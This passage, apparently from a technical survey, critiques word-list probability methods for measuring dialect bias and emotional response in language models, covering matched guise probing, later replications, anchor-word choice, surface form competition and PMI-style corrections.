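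Which words survive also depends on the tokenizer. If each model has its own list, differences between the models' scores may come from the words. Using only words that are a single token in every model avoids this, but each model added to the study can shorten the list.

Applying the same filter to names would distort the comparison it is meant to protect. Based on the percentages in the table above, keeping only names that are a single token in all 12 tokenizers would leave about 320 of the 3,533 white-associated names and about 30 of the 1,527 Black-associated ones.

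## Adjectives predicted for speakers of African American English

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models for bias without naming any group. They gave the models the same message in African American English (AAE, which later papers often call AAVE) and in Standardized American English (SAE), then compared the adjectives the models predicted for the speaker. They call the method matched guise probing, after a technique in which sociolinguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers.

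### One adjective, two dialects

The main data are 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation. "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", for example, becomes "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Each tweet goes into a template such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and the researchers read the probability of each adjective as the next token. For an adjective $x$, a template $v$ and $n$ pairs of tweets, where $t_a^i$ is the AAE tweet in pair $i$ and $t_s^i$ its translation, the score is

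$$q(x;v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid v(t_a^i))}{p(x \mid v(t_s^i))}.$$

Here is the calculation for *lazy* with three pairs and invented probabilities.

| Pair | After the AAE tweet | After the SAE tweet | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | −0.29 |

The mean is 0.27, so *lazy* is typically about 1.3 times as probable after AAE. A negative score would mean it is more probable after SAE. Hofmann and colleagues then averaged the scores over nine templates and, for models that came in several sizes, over the sizes.

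They repeated the test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently also tend to write about different things. These tweets aren't paired, so the formula adds up the probabilities for each dialect before taking the logarithm of the ratio. With the numbers above, it gives log(0.0062 / 0.0046) = 0.30.

### What cancels and what remains

An earlier section split a log-probability into a word base rate $b$, a target effect $c$ that is the same for every word, and an association $a$. For one pair of tweets, the log ratio is

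$$\left[c(t_a) - c(t_s)\right] + \left[a(x,t_a) - a(x,t_s)\right].$$

The formula compares each adjective with itself, so the adjective's base rate cancels out and no neutral prompt is needed. If *lazy* were ten times as probable in all six cells of the table, its score would still be 0.27. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the longer preprint of the study, proves that the base rate cancels out in both formulas.

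The target effect cancels in the score that subtracts negative words from positive ones, but it doesn't cancel here. If a model is more likely to continue an AAE tweet's template with *a* or *not* than with any adjective, every adjective's score falls, even though the model may associate the same traits with the speaker. The ranking of the adjectives doesn't change, but the sign of any one score is hard to interpret.

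Some of the base rate may also remain in the scores. As described earlier, models rely more on word frequency in some contexts than in others, but the proof divides by a single base rate for all contexts. AAE tweets are much harder for these models to predict. The smallest GPT-2 has an average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, of 460 on AAE and 141 on SAE. If the models are also less certain about the next word after AAE, common adjectives could become more likely relative to rare ones, regardless of meaning. Nobody has measured how large this effect is here.

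### From 84 adjectives to 37

The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies of American students' ethnic stereotypes published in 1933, 1951 and 1969, and from a 2012 study with the same design. From a list of 84 adjectives, participants picked the five that best described a group. Only 37 of the adjectives are single tokens in the vocabularies of all the models, so Hofmann and colleagues dropped the other 47 and removed them from the human results too. The "top five" for 1933 are therefore the most popular of the remaining words, which may not be the five that students chose most often.

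About ten of the 37 adjectives are plainly negative: *aggressive, cruel, dirty, ignorant, lazy, loud, rude, stubborn, stupid* and *suspicious*. Most of the rest are positive, such as *brilliant* and *loyal*, or fairly neutral, such as *quiet* and *conventional*.

To turn the adjectives into one number, the researchers used favourability ratings that the 2012 study had collected, on a scale from −2 to 2. *Cruel* has a rating of −1.81 and *brilliant* 1.86. The favourability $F$ is a weighted average of the ratings of the five top-ranked adjectives. With $f_i$ for the rating of the adjective in place $i$ and $q_i$ for its association score,

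$$F = w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_5 f_5, \qquad w_i = \frac{q_i}{q_1 + \dots + q_5}.$$

For the human studies, $q$ is the percentage of participants who chose the adjective. The other 32 adjectives do not affect $F$, even if some of the positive ones also lean towards AAE.

The weights also reintroduce the target effect. Suppose two adjectives have ratings of −1.5 and −0.5 and scores of 0.30 and 0.10. Their average rating, weighted by score, is −1.25. If a change in $c$ lowers both scores by 0.05, the average becomes −1.33. The distortion is probably small in practice, since Hofmann and colleagues got very similar results without weights.

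Many of the checks use a third measure, stereotype strength, which is the mean score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype of African Americans minus the mean score of all the others. Taking this difference removes the target effect. A strength of 0.10 means that the stereotypical adjectives become about 10% more likely relative to the others when the dialect changes from SAE to AAE.

OpenAI's interface revealed only GPT-4's five most likely tokens, so the researchers used a setting to restrict its predictions to the 37 adjectives, recorded the five visible probabilities, and divided the remainder equally among the other 32. If the visible five add up to 0.90, each of the others gets about 0.003, whether its true probability is 0.02 or 0.00001. These estimates are acceptable for finding the few most extreme adjectives but not for ranking all of them, so the researchers left GPT-4 out of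 every analysis that needed a full ranking. Restricting a model to the listed words also changes what the probabilities mean, as a later section explains.

### The models and the students of 1933

The table lists the five adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans or to AAE. "Overt" results come from templates that name the race, such as "The black person is", and "covert" results come from the dialect alone.

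| Source | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2 and RoBERTa, covert | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5, covert | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, covert | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-4, overt | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

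T5, the fifth model, has the same five covert adjectives as GPT-2 and RoBERTa, in a different order. The paper's covert and overt results differ sharply, and human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, seems to affect only the overt results. GPT-3, which had no such training, has an overt favourability of −0.22, and its successor GPT-3.5 has 1.05. (The journal article prints the first number without its minus sign, but the reported test statistic fits only the negative value.) Covert favourability changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03.

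Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment, and closest to those of 1933. They base the comparison with 1933 on a score for how highly a model ranks the adjectives that people chose. A perfect match scores 1 and a random ranking averages 0.16.

Agreement falls steadily from 1933 to 2012. But the 1933 top five has three negative words, including the top two, so any model that ranks negative words highly will tend to agree with it. To show how much this matters, the last column gives the expected score of a hypothetical model that ranks the ten negative adjectives first, in random order, followed by the other 27 in random order.

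| Human study | Range of four models | Average of the four | Negative words first, otherwise random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 0.32 to 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 1951 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 1969 | 0.20 to 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2012 | 0.19 to 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

General negativity reproduces most of the pattern. The models match the three older studies slightly better than the benchmark does. This may reflect something specific to those stereotypes, but four related models are too few to rule out luck. There is much stronger evidence that the models link AAE to negative words than that they have preserved the particular prejudices of the 1930s.

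The comparison with people is also limited because the students named traits they thought typical of a group, whereas $q$ measures the difference between two dialects. A trait scores zero if a model predicts it equally often for both dialects, no matter how often that is. The students were also describing a named race, so their task was closer to the overt test, where most of the models look *better* than people. The natural human benchmark for the covert test would be listeners who choose from the same adjectives after hearing the two dialects.

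The result doesn't depend only on the top five adjectives. The 2012 study published ratings for every adjective, and among the 37, how favourable an adjective was and how often people chose it were not clearly related (a correlation of 0.12). For the models, the correlation was −0.64.

### What the list leaves out

A list compiled to record ethnic stereotypes is well suited to testing whether a dialect evokes the stereotypes people hold about its speakers. The researchers could compare their results with human ones, and they could not pick adjectives to suit their models. But the list is a poor inventory of the ways people judge speech. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, people who heard an alibi in AAE judged the speaker more criminal, more working class, less educated, less comprehensible and less trustworthy. The 37 adjectives include no word for crime or class, and *ignorant*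 and *honest* only approximate the judgements about education and trust.

Gaps in the word list matter more when researchers apply the method to a new setting. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) adapts the method to four varieties of English and three housing scenarios. A landlord might care most about whether a tenant seems *reliable* or *responsible*, but neither word is among the 37 adjectives on the list.

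Some of the 37 adjectives are also ambiguous. *Suspicious* can mean that a person distrusts others or that others should distrust them. After a tweet with swear words, *rude* and *dirty* may describe the tweet rather than its author. The second ambiguity arose only when researchers applied the list to language models, because students in 1933 were describing a group and had no text to describe.

Hofmann and colleagues varied the templates, texts and models, but they did not try another set of adjectives. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* includes a similar check for word embeddings. It repeats the analysis with 100, 200 and 300 traits, then with nouns and verbs instead, and the main conclusions hold. For matched guise probing, the obvious test would be a second list of character adjectives with similar ratings.

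### Templates, dialect features and noisy text

The template made little difference to the covert results. The adjective scores from any two templates correlated at more than 0.70 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, more than 0.85 for T5, and more than 0.50 for GPT-3.5. Changing the texts affected GPT-3.5 more than changing the template. Its scores from the translated tweets and the unrelated tweets correlated at only 0.19, mainly because *musical* and *artistic* scored highly with the first set but not the second. For the other three models, the correlation between the two sets ranged from 0.70 to 0.83.

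Translation is a source of error. One of the printed pairs replaces a form of a racial slur, which the writer uses to mean any man, with *guy*. The slur could raise the probability of *rude* even if the model has no prejudice against the grammar of AAE. Another pair mistranslates *finna*, which means "about to", as "finally going to".

Hofmann and colleagues answer this objection well by testing eight features of AAE separately in very short phrases without slurs, such as "she be drinking" against "she's usually drinking". The average stereotype strength was positive for all eight features, ranging from 0.013 for dropping the *-s* in "she sings" to 0.111 for this use of *be*. It was also greater for sentences with at least three AAE features (0.069) than for sentences with one (0.029).

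They also asked whether the models dislike any departure from standard English. Every row below compares the text with an SAE version.

| Text | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| Tweets in AAE | 0.097 |
| SAE tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories in AAE | 0.029 |
| Stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
| *Finna* (AAE) | 0.070 |
| *Fixin to* (Southern US) | 0.033 |
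| "He am going" (an invented error) | −0.005 |

The researchers made the noisy tweets by altering about a quarter of the words at random. The altered text was far harder for the models to predict than AAE, yet its stereotype strength was only half as great. If the models were only reacting to unfamiliar text, the noisy tweets would have had the higher stereotype strength. Still, half is a lot for random errors. Hofmann and colleagues reply that some of the errors imitate AAE, for instance by deleting *is*, and the zero result for "he am going" supports this explanation.

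The p-values in these checks are probably too small, because neither the model versions nor the templates are independent. A typical test counts 90 observations by combining nine templates with ten model versions, which come from three models.

The strengths are also modest for a result described so strongly. GPT-3.5 has the highest overall figure, 0.187, which means the 1933 adjectives gain about 21% relative to the others. The top-five table shows which adjectives gain most, but not how much they gain.

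### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

The paper's other experiments replace the adjectives with words for decisions. In the first, the template ends in "is a" or "tends to be a", and the list has 84 single-token occupations. *Cook*, *soldier* and *guard* are among those most strongly linked to AAE, and *psychologist*, *professor* and *economist* are among those most strongly linked to SAE. On average, an occupation with a score 0.1 higher for AAE is 0.78 points lower on a nine-point prestige scale. The association explains 19% of the variation in prestige. The slope is negative for all four models tested, but for GPT-3.5 it is small and not significant.

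Hofmann and colleagues also report that occupations score −0.046 on average, and infer that the models are less likely to link AAE speakers with any job. The target effect weakens this inference, because after an AAE tweet a model may give more probability to words that aren't occupations, such as *friend* or *fool*. That would lower every job's score without implying that the speaker is unemployed. The link with prestige doesn't have this problem, since it depends on differences between jobs.

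For the verdicts, the template describes a defendant, quotes a tweet as the only statement, and ends in "He should be". The possible decisions are *acquitted* and *convicted*, and in a murder case *life* and *death*. This test compares two different words, so their base rates no longer cancel. The researchers therefore divided each word's probability by its probability in the same template without the tweet, and took the word with the higher ratio as the decision. They compared *high* and *low* in the same way for the speaker's IQ.

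| Decision | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted, all models tested | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Convicted, GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Sentenced to death, all models | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| Sentenced to death, GPT-4 | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Low IQ, all models | 67.0% | 60.3% |
| Low IQ, GPT-4 | 94.5% | 83.0% |

The table is informative mainly for the gap between its columns, because each percentage depends on the neutral template that sets the dividing line. GPT-4's 83% low-IQ rate for SAE speakers therefore doesn't show that it links ordinary tweets with low IQ. For the same reason, the conviction rate for SAE speakers ranges from 31% to 89% across the four sizes of GPT-2. The gap also varies between models. The largest GPT-2 has equal conviction rates for both groups, and the smaller RoBERTa and one version of T5 have higher death sentence rates for SAE speakers.

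These experiments test for consequences that the adjectives can't capture, and their results mostly point the same way. But they still compare next-token probabilities for words the researchers chose, so they share the weaknesses of the adjective test. T5 was left out of the conviction test because its vocabulary lacks *acquitted* and *convicted*, and nobody tried *released* and *jailed* instead. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are artificial. A later section covers whether such scores predict a model's behaviour in realistic tasks, and includes a 2026 study of Straattaal, a Dutch street language.

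### All the adjectives at once

The models in the 2024 study are out of date. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Mistral and several versions of Llama 3, and plotted the scores of all the adjectives, not just the top five, against their favourability. For Llama 3 the trend is U-shaped: very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives are associated more with AAE, and neutral ones more with SAE.

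With such a curve, a top-five list can mislead because it may contain only insults when compliments rank just below them. The mean of the positive words minus the mean of the negative words can also mislead, because the two ends would cancel and the score could be close to zero even though the model clearly treats the dialects differently.

In Llama 3 Instruct, the version with the most training on human preferences, the curve is flatter, but nearly all the adjectives lean towards SAE. Barnhart and colleagues suspect that training replaced one bias with another. The target effect is a more mundane possible explanation, since a model less inclined to continue an AAE template with an adjective would show the same pattern. Barnhart and colleagues also say that an unbiased model's trend should be a horizontal line at zero, but a horizontal line at any height would mean that favourability makes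 no difference.

Their overt results contradict the earlier ones. When the template names the race, the top five adjectives for African Americans are unfavourable on average in every model they tested. They warn that the overt scores are noisy because there are few racial labels to average over.

### Ratings side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but asked for ratings. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, which form six pairs of opposites such as intelligence and stupidity or determination and laziness. The models rated each tweet on its own and then next to its translation.

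When the models rated each tweet alone, SAE tweets received more favorable ratings on every trait. The gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, at more than half a standard deviation in all three models, and smallest for determination, at less than 0.2 standard deviations. Most gaps grew when the models rated the tweets side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. In side-by-side ratings, it gave AAE tweets 1.83 and SAE tweets 3.31 for articulation, and 3.00 and 3.03 for determination.

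The choice of traits matters as much here as the choice of adjectives did before. *Articulate* and *sophisticated* come close to describing standard English, so a low rating for AAE partly restates that the tweet is in AAE. The difference almost vanishes for determination, which has little to do with grammar. A study with six traits like articulateness would report a much larger bias than one with six like determination.

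Ratings for opposite traits are not always strongly negatively correlated. Ratings for politeness and rudeness correlate at between −0.83 and −0.87, but those for determination and laziness at only −0.15 to −0.35. Setting *determined* against *lazy* on a pair of evaluative lists would therefore not measure a single scale. When GPT-4.0-mini rates the tweets side by side, it rates the SAE tweets as more incoherent (2.80 against 2.22), although it also rates them as more articulate.

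Kondapally and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the direct comparison, but other things also changed. The models were asked about the "content" of single tweets, but for side-by-side tweets they were asked to give scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", which may have led them to judge the writer. Llama refused about 40% of the single tweets and 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. Its answers were also inconsistent, with self-consistency scores of only 0.05 to 0.27 across five repetitions. The other two models almost never refused, which makes their results more convincing.

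The paper also reports that naming the dialect worsens the bias in side-by-side ratings, and presents this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The two experiments are hardly comparable, because Kondapally and colleagues added the label "AAVE" to a tweet in AAE, while Hofmann and colleagues named the speaker's race and supplied no tweet.

Other tests don't rely on adjective probabilities. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) has 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about 35 matched pairs of texts in the two dialects, and compares how often they answer yes for each dialect. This avoids word base rates, although the researchers still choose what to ask about, such as toxicity or anger. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) uses no list of traits. It examines reward models, which score whole responses, and finds that they generally give higher scores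 to replies in mainstream white English, even when the user writes in African American English.

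## Positive and negative anchor words in a 2026 study of emotion in models

A May 2026 study by Venkatesh uses word lists to find where in a language model good and bad news take effect. Venkatesh checked the score with a second set of words, which Hofmann and colleagues did not do in their study of dialects. The check did not cover Venkatesh's main finding.

### Three prompts for each event

The study tests three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Venkatesh wrote 100 sets of prompts about academia, careers and personal life. One set consists of "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected from", and the neutral "I just received an email about my PhD program today".

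Each prompt gets the standard word-list score, the difference between two mean log-probabilities. The score gap is the score after the news minus the score after the neutral prompt. If $\Delta_w$ is the change in the log-probability of word $w$ from the neutral prompt to the news,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{w \in P}\Delta_w - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N}\Delta_w.$$

The words' base rates cancel out, as they do in the dialect study. The gap had the expected sign (positive for good news, negative for bad) in 79% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of news.

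Venkatesh also counts how often both signs are right within a set. This happened in 69% of sets for Llama, 80% for Qwen-1.5B and 85% for Qwen-3B. The paper compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but random guessing would get both signs right only 25% of the time, and a model that reacted only to the topic would never do so. The combined rates add little to the separate success rates for each sign, because they are about what those rates would produce if the two were independent. For Llama, 0.79 × 0.88 is 0.70. The test also can't rule out simple word matching, since a model that reacted only to the words *accepted* and *rejected* would pass.

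### Neutral words on the negative list

The positive words are *congratulations, congrats, happy, glad, wonderful, amazing, thrilled, proud, fantastic* and *excellent*. The negative words are *okay, noted, fine, ordinary, received* and *sorry*.

Of the negative anchors, only *sorry* clearly belongs with bad news. The others are flat, and *fine* is mildly positive. In an earlier blog post, *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, Venkatesh gives *okay*, *noted* and *fine* as the negative anchors and reads a negative score as "cold or somber". But a cold reply to news of a rejection, such as "noted", is different from a somber one, such as "how awful".

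Suppose bad news lowers the log-probability of every positive word by 3, raises that of *sorry* by 6 and leaves the other five negative words unchanged. The gap is −3 − 6/6 = −4, and three quarters of it comes from the drop in the positive words. A dull remark that lowered the positive words by 4 and left *sorry* and the other negative words unchanged would produce the same gap. The score may therefore distinguish enthusiasm from flatness more than good from bad.

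*Received* also appears in some of the neutral prompts, including the one about the PhD program, which is a further problem because models often repeat words from a prompt. If repetition raised the log-probability of *received* by 1.2 after the neutral prompt, the neutral score would fall by 0.2. Good and bad news would then both look 0.2 more positive by comparison.

Reading only one token creates an imbalance too. A reply to good news can open with "Congratulations", but a sympathetic reply is more likely to open with "I'm sorry", where *sorry* isn't the first token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) notes that words such as "The" and "A" rank high among language models' next-token predictions, so evaluative words share probability with many ordinary openings. On multiple-choice questions, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities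 are a poor indicator of the answers that chat models go on to write.

Venkatesh doesn't report how many of these words pass the single-token rule in each model. The list in the paper's appendix also lacks *congrats*.

### Two alternative pairs of lists

The appendix reports the score gaps recalculated with two other pairs of word lists. In the first pair, the positive words include *great*, *delighted* and *lucky*, and the negative words are *unfortunately*, *sadly*, *regret*, *disappointing*, *difficult* and *tough*. The second pair contrasts words such as *success* and *deserve* with *failed*, *rejected*, *denied*, *missed*, *lost* and *unfortunate*. The negative words in both pairs express or describe something bad, unlike those in the default list.

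The last three columns give rank correlations, which measure how similarly two pairs of lists order the 100 prompts by their gaps.

| Model and news | Mean gap, default | Mean gap, first alternative | Mean gap, second alternative | Default and first | Default and second | First and second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, good | 2.74 | 2.41 | 3.01 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Llama-1B, bad | −3.49 | −5.15 | −5.63 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
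| Qwen-1.5B, good | 4.82 | 3.11 | 4.98 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-1.5B, bad | −3.96 | −9.15 | −7.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-3B, good | 6.95 | 6.25 | 8.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-3B, bad | −9.16 | −20.19 | −15.20 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The mean gap has the expected sign in all 18 cases, which is good evidence that, on average, good news moves these models' predictions towards the positive words and bad news moves them away. The appendix doesn't include how many individual prompts had the expected sign.

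The size of the gap depends heavily on the word list. Bad-news gaps are 1.5 to 2.3 times as large with the alternative lists as with the default one, while good-news gaps change much less. The default negative words may hardly respond to bad news, but the alternative lists also change the positive words, and the paper doesn't give results for individual words. The second alternative list may also produce larger bad-news gaps because two of its words, *rejected* and *lost*, appear in some of the bad-news prompts.

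A log scale can make these differences look smaller than they are. For Qwen-3B, the default gap of −9.16 means bad news makes the positive words about 9,500 times less probable relative to the negative ones. With the first alternative, the factor is about 590 million, and neither number is a natural measure of how strongly the model reacts.

The choice of words can also reverse a comparison. With the default lists, Qwen-1.5B reacts more strongly to good news than to bad (4.82 against 3.96), but with either alternative it reacts more strongly to bad news. The three models keep the same order on every list, with Llama lowest and Qwen-3B highest, but the distances between them change. On bad news, Qwen-1.5B's gap is 13% larger than Llama's with the default lists and 78% larger with the first alternative. Llama and Qwen have different tokenizers, so the single-token rule may have left them with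 different words.

### What a rank correlation of 0.47 means

The paper's text and table attribute the lowest correlation, 0.47, to different models. The text attributes it to Llama's good-news results and explains it by that model's weak response to good news. The table lists it for Qwen-1.5B, and the mean gap in that row, 4.82, closely matches the 4.79 in Qwen-1.5B's main results. Llama's correlation for the same two pairs of lists is 0.65. The explanation does not fit Qwen-1.5B, which had the most reliable response to good news, with the right sign for 92% of prompts. The text also describes Llama's rankings as more stable for bad news than for good, but all three of its correlations are lower for bad news.

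A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the prompts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means that about a third of randomly chosen pairs of prompts would be ordered one way by gap size on one list and the opposite way on the other. Of the ten prompts with the largest gaps on one list, only about three would be in the top ten on the other. A researcher could not safely say that Qwen-1.5B reacts more strongly to a PhD acceptance than to a pay rise.

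Each correlation covers only good news or only bad news. Combining the two would raise the correlations, but mainly because the lists produce similar score differences between good and bad news.

In every row, the two alternative lists agree with each other more than either agrees with the default list. Venkatesh notes that the alternatives are probably more alike, possibly because their negative words are genuinely negative. The default list may measure something partly different.

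### The layers were not part of the test

The study's main claim is that models process bad news early and good news late. To test this, Venkatesh copied a model's internal activity from the news prompt into its run on the neutral prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded which layer changed the score most. For good news, that layer was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the network, and for bad news it was 14% to 27% of the way through.

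The appendix repeats this analysis separately for academia, careers and personal life, but always with the default lists. The study doesn't test whether the peaks move when the word lists change. The early peak could mark where enthusiasm drops, and a score with *unfortunately* or *sadly* on the negative list might peak later.

The paper also defines the peak ambiguously, as the layer with the "maximum patch effect," where the effect is a change in score. Bad news should lower the score, so the highest signed value would come from a layer where the copied activity raised the score or lowered it least. Elsewhere the paper refers to the effect's magnitude, which suggests that it used absolute values.

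*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also copied emotional activity between prompts in a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model, but measured whether the model's prediction moved towards the emotion in the source prompt. The effects peaked at layers 9 to 12 of 16, even though the emotions included rage and grief. The different measure could explain the later peak. Some comparisons also used only eight pairs of prompts.

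*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) used human ratings, rather than hand-picking, to divide 137 emotion words into 50 positive and 87 negative ones. For six Gemma 2 models, it then measured how highly the model's internal representation of each emotion ranked that emotion's own word among 256,000 tokens.

In the four smaller models, positive words ranked higher than negative words at the first layer, with median ranks of 1,000 to 1,900 against 6,700 to 11,300. This lead remained after controlling for word frequency. By the last layer, negative words ranked higher in all six models. This order looks like the reverse of the one Venkatesh reported, but reading a word from a layer doesn't show that the layer affects the output. Hollowell concludes that only a copying experiment on the same models could settle the question.

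### When near-synonyms compete

Near-synonyms such as *glad*, *happy* and *delighted* are also subject to the surface form competition described earlier. In Holtzman and colleagues' main example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is *whirlpool bath*, but a model gives much of its probability to *bathtub*, which isn't an option. *Whirlpool bath* can then score lower than *puddle*, even though the model has effectively found the right answer.

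A word-list score depends on which words lose probability when an unlisted word gains it. In this invented example, the list has only *good* and *bad*, and *great* is an unlisted synonym of *good*.

| Situation | *good* | *great* | *bad* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| *Great* gains from all other words equally | 0.067 | 0.400 | 0.033 | 0.69 |
| *Great* gains only from *good* | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.050 | −0.22 |

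In the second row, *good* and *bad* each lose a third of their probability, so the score doesn't change even though praise becomes much more likely. The third row gives numbers for the switch from *good* to *great* mentioned in the first section. The total probability of praise stays the same, but the score turns negative. Good news could have the same effect with the default list if it moved a model from *glad* to *delighted*.

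The correction that Holtzman and colleagues propose, already mentioned as a remedy for word base rates, divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short text that only sets up the type of task:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{task text})}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio is a form of the PMI described earlier for word counts. The correction had the best or tied-for-best accuracy in 62.5% to 87% of 16 tests, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model.

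Venkatesh's score gap already includes this correction, using the neutral prompt as the task text. The correction doesn't solve the problem in the table's third row. There, the news lowers the probability of *good* from 0.100 to 0.040, so dividing by the word's neutral probability leaves the whole drop in the score.

Holtzman and colleagues tried to show that competition caused the errors by reversing questions about cause and effect. They compared how likely "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" each made the ending "the bar closed", instead of comparing the two reasons as endings to "The bar closed because". With only one ending to score, there is no competition. If competition had been the main cause of the errors, uncorrected probabilities should have become clearly more accurate. They did in only four of the eight models, and in the largest their accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

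### Later findings on the correction

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much competition there can be. If $G_\ell$ is the set of all wordings that mean the same as a listed answer $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself, then

$$\text{competition} = \sum_\ell \left[P(G_\ell) - P(\ell)\right] \le 1 - \sum_\ell P(\ell).$$

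Nobody can list every synonym, but the listed answers are enough to check whether the missing ones could change the winner. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other wordings, which is too little to close the 0.20 gap. When most of the probability goes to openings such as "I" and "That", however, unlisted words could still change an emotion score.

Showing a model the possible answers in the prompt raised their total probability to nearly 1, but accuracy fell in some models. The PMI correction improved accuracy when the prompt didn't show the answers, and generally reduced it for the strongest instruction-tuned models. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the correction penalizes answers that suit many questions. A word like *great*, which suits many kinds of good news, could be penalized in the same way.

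More recent comparisons are mixed. In *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing models, PMI was the most accurate scoring method for two thirds of the models on one task and for none on another. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), Qian, Samuel and colleagues measured how clearly different methods separate a model's results from random guessing. PMI won 66% of its comparisons in models with 2 billion parameters but only 17% in three models with 7 to 9 billion. Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters worked better than PMI overall. Qian and colleagues treat the change with model size as suggestive because they tested so few larger models.

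All these studies used tasks with correct answers, but there is no correct probability for *glad* after news of a pay rise, so the studies can't show which correction makes an emotion score more valid.

Two 2026 projects address competition during training. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) rewards a model for the total probability of all the words that would fit, such as *placed*, *attached* and *put*. *Conceptizer* (2026) trains a model to predict a concept shared by several synonyms as well as the next token. Someone still has to decide which words count as synonyms, and neither method helps a researcher who wants to measure an existing model.

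## Normalizing probabilities over the word list

Bias researchers have used a close variant of the PMI correction since 2019. RPAM, a 2026 method, instead rescales the probabilities of the listed words so that they add up to one. This fixes a fault in raw probability scores, but it also makes each word's score depend on the other words on the list.

### Dividing by a hidden-word baseline

Kurita and colleagues designed the log-probability bias score for BERT in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. To test whether BERT links programming with men, they gave it "___ is a programmer" and read the probabilities of *he* and *she* in the gap. They then hid the job as well, leaving "___ is a ___", and read both probabilities again. The score is

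$$\log\frac{p(\text{he} \mid \text{programmer})}{p(\text{he} \mid \text{job hidden})} - \log\frac{p(\text{she} \mid \text{programmer})}{p(\text{she} \mid \text{job hidden})}.$$

Dividing each pronoun's probability by its probability with the job hidden removes the model's general preference for one pronoun from the score. Suppose BERT gives *he* a probability of 0.50 and *she* 0.10 when the job is *programmer*, and 0.30 and 0.06 when the job is hidden. The ratio is 5 in both cases, so the score is zero. Without the correction, the score would be 1.61, the log of that ratio, which would suggest a strong link with men. If another job gives both pronouns 0.10, its score is −1.61, which indicates a link with women that the uncorrected probabilities don't show. Some researchers would call the general preference for *he* a gender bias in its own right, and this score doesn't measure it.

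The method works for evaluative words too. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) gives an example that compares *orchid* with *termite* in "The ___ is filthy", divides each word's probability by its value in "The ___ is ___", and repeats the procedure with *pleasurable* in place of *filthy*. Models that predict only the next token have no hidden words, so *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) puts a neutral word in the prompt instead, and someone has to choose that word. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, still include the score in a software package, along with a version for more than two groups that takes the variance of the groups' log ratios. The variance shows how far the groups differ but not which one the model favours.

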